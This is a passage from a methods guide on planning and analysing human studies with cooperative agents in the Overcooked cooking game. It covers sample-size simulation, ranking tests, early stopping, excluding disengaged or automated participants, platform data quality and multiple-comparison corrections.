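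Scores need a more detailed simulation, because they have more sources of variation. The usual analysis is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the average gap between methods along with the variation between people, between agents and between episodes. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the final analysis first, because it determines what the artificial data must contain.
2. Set the target gap and a variance for skill, participant-by-method variation, training seeds and episodes.
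3. Generate one artificial study with the planned number of people, agents and episodes.
4. Fit the mixed model and record whether it finds a significant gap in the right direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The share of successes is the power.
6. Change the number of people or agents until the power is high enough, then try again with less favourable variances.

In the pseudocode below, normal(v) means a random draw from a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of v:

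```
successes = 0
repeat 2000 times:
    for each method and each of its seeds:
        agent_effect = normal(0.05)
    for each person:
        skill = normal(0.5)
        for each method:
            fit = normal(0.1)
            repeat 4 times:
                choose one of the method's agents
                score = average + method_gap + skill + fit
                        + agent_effect + normal(1)
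    fit the model: score ~ method + (method | person) + (1 | agent)
    if p < 0.05 and the gap has the right sign:
        successes = successes + 1
power = successes / 2000
```

In the model line, "(method | person)" lets people differ both in skill and in the size of the gap between methods, while "(1 | agent)" lets agents from the same method differ. Without the agent term, researchers could again mistake a good agent for a good method. Card and colleagues similarly note that, when people rate text, a simulation that treats all raters as identical may overestimate the power.

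To make the scores more realistic, the researchers can convert them to numbers of soups, round them down to whole numbers and replace negative values with zero. They can also remove some participants' data at random to imitate dropouts, or add a practice effect and the planned order of play.

Two checks can catch most programming errors. With the gap set to zero, about 5% of the artificial studies should be significant. With the seed variance set to zero and 62 people, a gap of 0.3 should give power of about 79%, which agrees with the table after the t-test's small correction. Results also vary from run to run, but with 2,000 repetitions an estimate of 80% is accurate to within about 2 percentage points, which is good enough for planning.

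Some mixed models fail to produce an answer, especially when there are few agents. Judd and colleagues recommend starting with every source of variation that the design can estimate and, if the model fails, removing complicated interactions that are likely to be close to zero. A model that fails in simulation would probably fail on the real data too. Judd and colleagues also provide a web calculator for studies with two samples, which is quicker when the design is simple.

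### When participants rank the agents

Some studies ask participants to rank the agents instead of scoring them. These studies usually use the Friedman test, which checks whether the agents' average ranks differ by more than would be expected by chance. The corresponding effect size is Kendall's W, which is 0 when the agents' average ranks are all equal and 1 when all participants give the same ranking.

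Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, used this test in a chatbot study of whether people would notice techniques that improve a language model's theory of mind, its ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. They recruited 100 people from Prolific, who each discussed a problem such as poor sleep or a job crisis. In each of three rounds, participants ranked answers from several versions of the same model without knowing which was which. Half compared four versions of GPT-4o, and the other half five versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

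The researchers calculated the sample size before the study. With n people and m systems, the Friedman statistic is

n × (m − 1) × W

For 80% power at the 5% level, n(k − 1)W has to be about 10.9 with four systems and 11.9 with five, where n is the number of participants, k is the number of systems and W measures how much participants agree. These values come from the noncentral chi-square distribution, which describes the test statistic when there is a real difference. Gong and colleagues chose a W of 0.10 as a weak but noticeable level of agreement. This requires 10.9 / (3 × 0.10), or 37 people, with four systems and 11.9 / (4 × 0.10), or 30 people, with five. They recruited 50 for each model.

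The same calculation gives the sample for other values:

| Kendall's W | Four systems | Five systems | Six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 37 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 73 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.02 | 182 | 150 | 129 |

Adding a system doesn't by itself reduce the number of participants needed, although it may look that way from the rows. If the new system is no better or worse than average, W falls and the required sample size goes up again.

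If the average ranks of four agents are evenly spaced, a W of 0.10 means that the best agent has an average rank of about 2.0 and the worst about 3.0, whereas chance would give each agent 2.5. A difference of this size seems a reasonable target for a cooking study with four agents, and the 36 people in *CooT* were almost enough to detect it.

Gong and colleagues found much less agreement than they had planned for. W was 0.0152 for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) and 0.00394 for Llama (p = 0.94). If 50 people ranked at random, W would average 0.02, so both results are slightly below the level expected by chance. The study had over 90% power to detect a W of 0.10 in each group, which makes agreement of that size unlikely.

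Both p-values match 50 rankings, so the analysis counted each person once. There were 151 rounds of ranking for each model, and treating every round as independent would have lowered the first p-value from 0.52 to about 0.08 for the same W.

W can be low even when participants see clear differences between the systems. If half the participants strongly prefer one agent and the other half strongly prefer its rival, the average ranks are equal and W is close to zero. Comments in the chatbot study suggest such a split, since some people liked sympathetic answers and others wanted short lists of things to do. A sample chosen to detect agreement may be far too small to investigate this disagreement.

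### Planning for precision

A study with 80% power can still leave the size of the gap very uncertain. With 62 people and four episodes per method, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.21 either side of the estimate. If the study finds a gap of 0.3, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.51, or about 0.1 to 0.6 soups. The new method is probably better, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the improvement justifies switching.

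Researchers who care about the size of the gap can plan for a narrow enough interval instead of for a significant result. Lakens gives the formula for a single average, and for a gap between two methods played by the same people it becomes

N = 1.96² × 2 × (participant-by-method variance + episode variance / k) / margin²

where the margin is half the width of the interval. With four episodes per method, a margin of 0.2 needs 68 people, 0.15 needs 120 and 0.1 needs 269. The formula doesn't include the true gap, so the researchers don't have to guess it. They still need a good estimate of the variances, and if the claim is about training methods, they need to add the seed variance as well.

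Choosing the margin is harder. Lakens knows of no literature on how to choose one, and agrees with an argument that most people who plan for precision want to distinguish one effect from another, which is what a hypothesis test does. In practice, the margin often depends on a decision that the results will inform. If a research group would adopt a method that adds half a soup and ignore one that adds nothing, it needs a margin below a quarter of a soup to distinguish the two.

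Precise estimates are also useful to later researchers. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, Campos and Adorno (2024) had each participant do a task twice with an artificial agent, once when it used only speech, sounds and on-screen information, and once when it also used facial expressions and eye movements. They used Bayesian estimation rather than p-values to produce a range of plausible values for each effect. Another group can start its own analysis from that range and update it with new data. Studies of cooking agents could build on one another in this way, but this works best when they share layouts and episode lengths, which they rarely do.

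### Stopping early

A study with a fixed sample size recruits more participants than it needs when the effect is larger than expected. In a sequential design, researchers analyse the data at several planned points, called looks, and stop if the result is already clear. This suits online studies because recruitment is quick and can proceed in batches.

Testing the data repeatedly at the usual 5% level raises the overall false positive rate, since each look is another chance of a false positive. With three equally spaced looks, the rate is about 11%, and with five it is about 14%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson helped make doctors aware of the problem by publishing a simple table of stricter thresholds.

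There are several ways to set those thresholds. Pocock's method uses the same one at every look, and *Sequential Analysis*, a later chapter of the textbook by Lakens, puts it at p < 0.0221 for three looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict at first and ends close to the usual level. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares the two for three looks and 90% power. Applied to a gap of 0.3 with four episodes per method, for which a fixed study would need 82 people, they work out as follows:

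| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Looks after | 32, 64 and 96 people | 28, 56 and 84 people |
| Standard errors needed at each look | 2.29, 2.29, 2.29 | 3.47, 2.45, 2.00 |
| Average number of people if the gap is 0.3 | about 60 | about 66 |
| Average number of people if there is no gap | about 94 | about 84 |

With Pocock's thresholds, the study has a 39% chance of stopping after the first 32 people if the gap is 0.3. However, the maximum sample is larger, and the study will usually reach it if there is no gap. O'Brien–Fleming reduces the average sample slightly less when there is a gap but needs at most two more people than the fixed design, so it looks like the better choice for a group that isn't sure its method works. Researchers can also plan to stop for futility if the results so far make a significant finding very unlikely.

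Exclusions make it difficult to run each interim analysis after an exact number of participants. Alpha spending solves this by fixing in advance how quickly the study uses up its 5% false positive rate as data arrive. *Alpha Spending* explains that researchers then don't need to specify the number or exact timing of the analyses, since they can recalculate the significance thresholds. But they must not schedule an extra analysis because the latest results seem promising. Recruiting in batches that complete a balanced set of playing orders also helps, so that practice doesn't favour one agent in an early analysis.

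Early stopping exaggerates the gap, because a study is more likely to stop when its estimate happens to be high. After 32 people, Pocock's threshold corresponds to an observed gap of 0.34, so every study that stops there in favour of the better method overestimates a true gap of 0.3. A group that needs an accurate estimate should set a minimum sample size or use a method that adjusts for the stopping rule.

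Sequential designs are still limited by the number of training seeds. If the first interim analyses all use the same few agents, the study may stop early because one of them is unusually good. New batches of participants should therefore be paired with new agents, and each interim analysis should account for the variation between agents.

### When the budget is fixed

Many groups know how many people they can afford before they know what they want to detect. They can then run the power calculation in reverse and ask which gaps the study could find. Lakens calls this a sensitivity power analysis and recommends reporting it for several levels of power, together with the smallest observed gap that would be significant. For 40 people who play both methods, the main table's assumptions give:

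| Episodes per method | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected with 80% power | With 90% power | With 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

If the smallest difference of interest is 0.3, the study in the first row is hardly worth running, while the one in the third row is adequate for a claim about particular agents. The extra episodes in the third row would cost $3.50 per person at 25 cents each, or $140 for the whole study. Dropping a less important method or layout would make time for them without lengthening the session.

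Even a small study can be worthwhile if someone has to make a decision anyway. Suppose a developer must release one of two agents and will choose the one with the higher average score. If the true gap is 0.3, the developer will choose the better agent 87% of the time after a study in which ten people play four episodes with each agent, and 99% of the time with 40 people. The 40-person study has only 62% power at the usual significance level, because reaching significance requires much stronger evidence than choosing the higher score. The usual level makes sense for a scientific claim, but the developer loses little by choosing the worse of two nearly equal agents.

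Other decisions fall in between, because switching agents has some downside and the developer wants some protection against a false positive. A compromise power analysis sets the significance level by balancing false positives against missed differences. With 40 people, four episodes and a gap of 0.3, the usual 5% level leaves a 38% chance of missing the gap. Raising the level to 18% lowers that chance to 18%, which makes the two errors equally likely. A journal is unlikely to accept that level as the standard of evidence for a new method, but it may suit an internal choice between two agents when both mistakes are about equally bad.

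A small study may also contribute to a later analysis that combines several studies. Lakens accepts this as a justification only if the researchers share their data and someone is reasonably likely to do the combined analysis. For cooking studies, the shared data should include every episode's score, labelled by person, layout, method and training seed, because nobody can re-estimate the variances from each method's average alone.

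## Inattentive, uncooperative and automated participants

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that everyone tries to cook, but some participants in online studies leave the keyboard, get in the agent's way on purpose or let software play for them. Keeping or removing their data can change whether a result is statistically significant, as it did in the first human study with Overcooked.

### The games that Carroll and colleagues removed

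Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five standard layouts with one kind of agent, trained by self-play, by population training or against a behaviour-cloned human. At five games each, the study should have produced 300 games.

After collecting the data, the researchers reviewed the games by hand and removed 41. Some were broken because the person had done nothing or the game had ended early. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers guessed that these people wanted to see where the agent would fail, since they had been told in the instructions that their partner was an AI.

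| Test | After removals | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference among the three agents | F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01 | F(2,250) = 4.10, printed as p < .01 |
| Behaviour cloning against self-play | p = .01 | p = .06 |
| Behaviour cloning against population training | p < .01 | p < .01 |

The lead over self-play is significant at the usual 5% level only after the uncooperative games are removed. Removing them changed the average scores little but made them more precise.

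One of the printed p-values is wrong. When an F-test compares three groups, its p-value has an exact formula:

p = (1 + 2F/df)^(−df/2)

Here df is the second number in the brackets after F. For all the data, p is (1 + 8.2/250)^(−125), or 0.018, which is below .05 but not .01. For the data after removals, p is 0.0018, which agrees with the paper. Both tests have more degrees of freedom than 60 people could provide, and the two values differ by 26 rather than 41, so the analysis of "all the data" probably still leaves out some of the broken games.

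### How disengaged players reduce power

Suppose a share q of players produce scores that have nothing to do with the agent. The gap between two methods is then zero for these players, so the average gap shrinks to 1 − q times its true size. Because the required sample depends on the square of the gap, it grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − q)²

This is 1.4 times at 15% and twice at 30%. The table applies it to the earlier plan, in which 62 people play four episodes with each of two agents. That plan has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.3.

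| Disengaged players | Power with 62 people | People needed if everyone stays in | People to recruit if researchers remove every disengaged player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 62 | 62 |
| 5% | 76% | 69 | 66 |
| 15% | 66% | 86 | 73 |
| 30% | 50% | 127 | 89 |

Removing disengaged players takes fewer recruits than keeping them and enlarging the sample to compensate, but researchers have to identify them first. If 30% of players are disengaged and researchers identify only half of those, they need to recruit about 108 people.

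The formula also assumes that disengaged players' scores vary as much as everyone else's. Someone who scores zero with every agent adds almost no noise to a within-participant comparison, because the difference between their scores is always zero. If all the disengaged players in the last row were like this, 91 people would be enough even without removing anyone. When separate groups are compared, zeros do more harm because they increase the spread of scores. If engaged players average 60 points with a standard deviation of 40, a study in which 30% of people score zero needs 2.4 times as many participants, while the formula gives about twice as many.

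### When an idle partner changes the question

In a cooking game, a disengaged player's score often depends on the agent. If the person stands still in Cramped Room, the agent can cook alone, and the score measures how well it does so. When Carroll and colleagues collected games between pairs of people to train their human models, they removed pairs that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. In Cramped Room, the cut-off was 220 points in about 1,200 steps. That is equivalent to between three and four soups in a 400-step game, so a capable agent can score well with no help.

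In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone, so every agent scores zero with an idle partner. In Coordination Ring, an idle person can block the narrow loop. The self-play agents in the 2019 study usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. An idle person never gives way, so an agent that can turn round would have a much larger advantage with an idle partner than with one who is trying.

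The average gap in a study is a mixture:

observed gap = (1 − q) × gap with engaged players + q × gap with disengaged players

Suppose engaged people score 10 points more with agent B than with agent A, but A cooks better alone and leads by 40 points when the person does nothing. If 15% of players are idle, B's average lead falls to 2.5 points. At 20% it disappears, and at 30% A leads by 5 points. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

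Idle players can also exaggerate a gap. In simulations by Strouse and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play's lead over its reduced version was larger with a partner that acted at random than with a human proxy. Researchers can check for both problems before recruiting anyone by running each agent on each layout with a partner that stands still. If the agents' solo scores differ widely, even a few idle participants could distort the comparison.

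### Data quality on different platforms

The proportion of careless participants depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to people from five sources and used several checks to identify meaningful respondents. Each meaningful respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch (another recruitment service), $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through the survey company Qualtrics.

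Participants on the first three platforms received $0.96. Once the platforms' fees are added, these costs imply that about two thirds of respondents were usable on Prolific, but only about a quarter on Mechanical Turk. If the same proportions held for a cooking study that paid $10, each usable player would cost about $20 on Prolific and $45 on Mechanical Turk.

Both groups had approval ratings of at least 95%, so the rating did little to protect the study on Mechanical Turk. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* gives a likely reason. Academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes, whatever the quality of their data, so careless workers can keep good ratings.

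*From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research* (Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe, 2023) used a task closer to a cooking game than a survey is. People remembered letters while checking sums, and answered with one of two keys. The 300 people from Prolific were almost indistinguishable from students who did the task online. The 196 from Mechanical Turk differed so much that the researchers stopped recruiting there early. Testing students online instead of in a laboratory lowered data quality only slightly.

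The gap between platforms was still there in 2026. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found that human data quality was highest on platforms that recruit their own participants and lowest on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, so the finding by Douglas and colleagues, who had no connection to any platform, is useful support.

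Even a good platform supplies some bad data, usually 5% to 10%, according to the psychologist Justin Sulik in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The same article describes research which found that people were behind Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor answers, though many had assumed that these accounts were bots. Of the respondents, 96% used Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, and video interviews confirmed the finding. The researchers also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk identification numbers.

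For cooking-game studies, a 2019 exclusion rate is a poor guide to a study run today. The 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues lost about 14% of its expected games. More recently, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) tested an Overcooked agent with 71 people aged 18 to 31 and kept 68 of them.

### Participants who use language models

Many participants now ask a chatbot to write their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people copied, pasted and typed. They suspected language-model use if someone copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected it for 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

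People who used a chatbot for the writing seem to have been careless elsewhere too. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin found that every chatbot they tried answered it correctly, and suggest that the suspected users clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without much attention. The suspected users also took longer to finish than other participants, so removing the fastest respondents would not have caught them.

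When the researchers asked another 50 Prolific users not to use AI, they suspected none of them of using it. With samples this small, a drop from four to zero could easily be chance, but the request is easy to make. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

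### AI agents that complete whole studies

A more serious possibility is that software completes the entire study without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an artificial respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) shows that such software needs little money or skill. The researchers had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each, and three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer with no usage fees. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. The wording of free-text answers distinguished agents from people best.

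The number of such agents already taking studies is disputed. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* detected them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less elsewhere. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from older kinds of scripts rather than language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and found failure rates from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, with Prolific at the low end.

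Part of the disagreement comes from false alarms. In the second study, 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person also failed the tests. If the tests catch every agent, a 6% failure rate corresponds to slightly under 4% agents, and fewer if online participants are less careful than people tested in person. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the first study's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but a detector that misses 2% of agents could still catch all 125. Westwood also objects that outside researchers can't check the detector because Prolific has not released it.

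### Which of these threats reach a real-time game

A chatbot that writes survey answers can affect the comments and ratings that participants give after playing, but it can't control a cook during the game. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that language model use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work, so a study that relies on written comments about its agents is more exposed than one that relies on game scores.

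General-purpose AI agents could open the game, but most are too slow to play it. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on ten psychology experiments in a browser. The researchers had to switch off the response deadlines, and the models took up to ten times longer than people to respond. Only 167 of 400 sessions passed all the completion checks. A stronger model finished more reliably, but it also worked without deadlines.

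*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simple video games that kept running while the models were thinking. GPT-6.1-sol did better than a faster model in most of the games when they paused for each decision, but it scored 1.5 out of 100 when they kept running. It took about 19 seconds per response, which would allow about three decisions in a one-minute cooking game. The faster model took about half a second and scored 13.5, which rose to 24.2 after GPT-6.1-sol studied the faster model's failures and wrote instructions for it. The need to respond quickly therefore protects a cooking game from automated participants for now, but less securely than it did a year ago.

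Bots written for a single task are a greater danger. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that bots might already have taken part in one of their reaction-time experiments on Prolific. Chetverikov's reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared their data with results from people tested offline and found that unusual response times don't show that a participant is a bot. It also argued that building a bot for one task would cost more than the bot could earn.

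The original researchers accepted the first point, but they showed in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that prompting alone could produce bots that perform three typical online tasks, which weakens the argument about cost. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* describes a harder case, a live reaction-time test in which a bot scored within the normal human range. Reaching that range took seven revisions of the code and close study of that particular experiment.

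Overcooked may be easier to automate than most experiments. Its code is public, many groups use the same five kitchens, and the trained agents in these studies already play it quickly. Someone could connect one of these agents to a browser and use it in several studies. No published cooking study has reported such a bot, and a few dollars per session is a weak incentive to make one. People who don't try are still a larger problem for scores than bots are.

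### Checks before the first scored game

The best time to remove a participant is before they meet any of the agents being tested. The agents can't yet have influenced the participant's behaviour, so the removal can't favour one of them, though it may narrow the range of people to whom the results apply.

A study can first screen participants by requiring a computer with a keyboard and accepting only one person per internet address. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Relatives or students on the same network can share an address, so a match is better treated as a reason to look more closely than as proof of fraud.

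A practice level that participants must pass is probably the most useful safeguard. Many studies already include practice. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, for example, participants read instruction screens and then tried the controls in a solo game. Researchers can turn this into a test by asking participants to make two soups within two minutes and allowing a second attempt. Anyone who passes has a working keyboard, an acceptable connection and a basic grasp of the recipe. An idle person, a script that presses random keys and a slow AI agent would all fail.

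A higher pass mark screens out more inattentive, uncooperative and automated participants, but if it is too high, it also removes real novices, who may be the people a cooperative agent is supposed to help. Researchers can run a small pilot to see how many honest novices pass. People who fail should still be paid for their time, and the study's budget has to cover this.

If people in the 2019 study obstructed the agents because they were curious about AI, it would also help to explain in the instructions that the pair shares one score and that the study depends on both cooks trying. Researchers could offer a few minutes of free play with an agent at the end, when it can no longer affect the results.

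### Incentives and monitoring during play

Paying for each soup gives people a reason to cook rather than test the agent's limits. In Strouse and colleagues' study, soup bonuses made up most of the average participant's pay.

In a between-participant study, people assigned a worse agent earn smaller performance bonuses, and some may notice and give up. In a within-participant study, everyone plays with the same methods, so earnings are more even. If separate groups are unavoidable, the researchers can top up the lower-paid group's bonuses afterwards.

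The game can also detect idleness directly. If the participant hasn't pressed a key for ten seconds, it can show a reminder and record the time. It can record when they switch to another browser tab, too. The reminder has to work the same way for every agent, and it shouldn't pause the game, because a pause would give the participant extra time to plan.

A full input log is more useful than a label of "active" or "idle". It should contain the time of every key press, both cooks' positions and every object that either cook picks up or puts down. Researchers can then calculate how long each person stood still and how many onions they delivered, and other groups can try different exclusion rules on the same data. Researchers may also find suspicious patterns in the log, such as key presses at perfectly regular intervals, but Chetverikov's reply is a good reason not to exclude anyone on timing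 alone.

Attention checks help mainly with the questionnaires. Douglas and colleagues warn that the checks can change how people experience a survey and that careless people sometimes pass them. Attentive people also fail occasionally. If they miss any one check 5% of the time, a study with four checks would exclude 19% of them by removing everyone who fails at least once, or 1.4% by removing only those who fail at least twice.

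Ordinary survey questions can also help detect inattention. The survey by Zhang and colleagues mixed unfavourable statements about each agent with favourable ones, such as that it had adapted to the player. Someone who strongly agrees with every statement about all six agents probably hasn't read the statements. A single contradictory answer is much weaker evidence of inattention, because an agent can adapt to a person and still be annoying.

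### Why exclusion rules can bias a comparison

Once participants start playing with the test agents, their behaviour depends partly on the agent. Someone may stop pressing keys because they're bored, because the agent has trapped them in a corner, or because it cooks so well alone that they have nothing to do. A rule that removes idle players excludes all three cases, although the study should measure the last two.

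Such a rule can reverse a result. Suppose separate groups play with agents A and B, and 20% of each group are novices. Experienced players average 60 points with either agent. Novices average 30 with B, but they find A so confusing that they give up and score zero.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 48 | 54 |
| Average after removing idle players | 60 | 54 |

B is the better partner by 6 points, but after the exclusions A appears better by 6, because they removed A's failures and kept the novices paired with B. A within-participant design doesn't solve this problem, because excluding people who gave up with A also removes the largest differences in B's favour.

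Carroll and colleagues removed 15 games with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the agent trained against a behaviour-cloned human. If the groups were equal in size, these are 15%, 11% and 15% of the games, and differences that small could easily be chance. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but people might still have had different reasons for obstructing each agent, such as curiosity with one and frustration with another.

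The person who applies the rule can also introduce bias. A researcher who knows which agent is their own may see a bad game with it as sabotage but a bad game with a rival as a fair result. Carroll and colleagues don't say whether whoever inspected the recordings knew which agent was playing. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, two of the researchers checked the recordings independently, which guards against one person's mistakes but not a preference both share.

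Hiding the agent's name may not be enough, because researchers often recognise their agent from its movements. It is safer to show reviewers only the human's cook and key presses, or to let a program apply a numerical rule. For example, a study might exclude anyone who pressed no keys in the first 20 seconds of every game, including practice, since few agents could cause that.

Score is a particularly bad basis for exclusion because it is the outcome the study compares. Carroll and colleagues reasonably applied score cut-offs to pairs of people when building a human model, but using those cut-offs to remove games with test agents would hide each method's worst failures.

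Researchers should decide their exclusion rules before they collect data, preferably in a public preregistration. Otherwise they may choose whichever rule gives the better result, even unintentionally. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a study compares them once with all the data and once with a random 14% removed. Reporting only the more favourable analysis raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 7%. Trying several rules would raise it further.

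### People who leave before the end

Dropout causes the same kind of bias as exclusion, except that the participant decides. People who dislike an agent may close the browser halfway through, and the remaining scores will then make the agent look better than it is.

Paid studies can easily overlook dropouts. Douglas and colleagues recorded none on the paid platforms, because only people who submitted the survey were paid. Among students who took part for course credit, 18% left the survey unfinished. A cooking-game study that downloads only completed sessions would also miss its dropouts. The game server should therefore record each person when they start, and which agent they were playing with if they leave.

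Suppose 50 people finish with each agent and average 60 points, but another 10 quit while playing with A and 2 while playing with B. If the researchers count the missing scores as zero, A averages 50 points and B about 58. Zero may be too harsh, since some people leave because of a bad connection, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on how the researchers treat missing scores. A difference in how many people quit with each agent is also a finding.

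### Reporting results with and without exclusions

The safest main analysis includes everyone who passed the practice level and started the first scored game. A second analysis can then apply the preregistered exclusions. Carroll and colleagues published their results with and without the removals, along with the number of games they removed for each agent, so readers could see that the comparison with self-play depended on the removals. A report should also give the reason for each removal and the number of people who started.

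When the analyses with and without the excluded players agree, the exclusions don't matter much. When they disagree, it helps to compare the size of the gap before the p-values. If the gap is similar but less certain with all the data, as in the 2019 study, the disengaged players have probably added noise, and a larger sample could settle the question. If the gap shrinks sharply or changes direction, the agents probably behave differently with people who don't cooperate, and the researchers should examine those games separately.

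The analyses with and without exclusions are also useful for different purposes. A scientist studying how well an agent coordinates with a willing partner may care more about the result after exclusions. A company that plans to release the agent also needs to know how it performs with the customers who will wander off, block doorways and test its limits.

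## Comparing many agents, layouts and survey questions

A study of ordinary size can involve dozens of statistical tests. The study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, had six agents, two layouts and seven survey statements. Comparing the scores of one new method with those of five rivals takes 10 tests, one per rival on each layout. Comparing the survey ratings takes 35 more, one per rival on each statement, even if the researchers pool the two layouts.

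At the 5% level, a test of two equal methods has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. If all 45 tests were independent and no method differed from any other, the chance of avoiding false positives in all of them would be 0.95^45, or 10%. The family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, would therefore be 90%. Such a study would produce 2.25 false positives on average, with a 68% chance that at least one favoured the new method.

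Published figures for the chance of at least one false positive can differ for the same number of tests because some include only false positives that favour the new treatment. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, uses this method and gives about 22% for ten independent measures. Counting false positives in both directions gives 40%.

### When the tests share data

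The 45 tests are not independent. All five comparisons on a layout use the same scores for the new agent, so if its games happen to go well, it will look better in all five. If the methods have equal numbers of games and equally variable scores, any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) uses the same value for drug trials in which several treatments share a control group. At that correlation, the family-wise error rate for five tests is 18%, compared with 23% if the tests were independent. Different people played on each layout, so the two layouts' score tests are independent of each other, and the rate for all ten is 33% instead of 40%.

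The ratings are probably related too, because an agent that gets in the way is likely to be frustrating as well. If the seven answers had nothing to do with one another, the rate for all 45 tests would be about 84%. If they always moved together, it would be about 45%. (Both figures assume that ratings are unrelated to scores.)

The average number of false positives is still 2.25, however strongly the tests are correlated. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) points out that correlation concentrates the false positives in fewer studies, so a study that has one is more likely to have several. For example, one lucky set of games could make an agent appear better than four rivals.

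### Correcting one set of results

Suppose a study compares a new method with five other methods on one layout and gets these p-values. The last two columns give the thresholds for two of the corrections.

| Rival | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Population training | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
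| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.032 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| MEP | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Without correction, the new method is significantly better than every rival except MEP.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.01. Only the result against self-play passes. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives a short proof that the correction keeps the chance of any false positive to 5% or less. If M₀ of the M comparisons involve equal methods, the chance of at least one false positive among them is at most M₀ × 0.05/M, which can't exceed 5%. The proof doesn't require independent tests. It also holds when only some of the methods are equal, so the researchers can make a claim about each rival separately.

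Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can find more differences, never fewer, so it is usually the better choice. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. Here 0.011 is below the second threshold of 0.0125, so the result against population training passes too. The procedure stops at behaviour cloning, which fails at the third threshold of 0.0167.

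Dunnett's test compares several methods with one reference method, here the new one. It accounts for the correlation between the comparisons, which arises because they all use the reference method's scores. In a large sample, a gap has to exceed 2.51 standard errors (p = 0.012), compared with 2.58 for Bonferroni. The differences between the new method and both self-play and population training are again significant.

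Tukey's test compares every method with every other. Six methods form 15 pairs, and the threshold rises to 2.85 standard errors (p = 0.0044), so only the result against self-play passes. Bonferroni correction for 15 tests would require p below 0.0033, and no result would pass. A researcher who doesn't care whether population training beats behaviour cloning has no reason to correct for all 15 comparisons.

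The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. Fictitious Co-Play's p-value of 0.032 is below its threshold of 0.04, so four results are significant.

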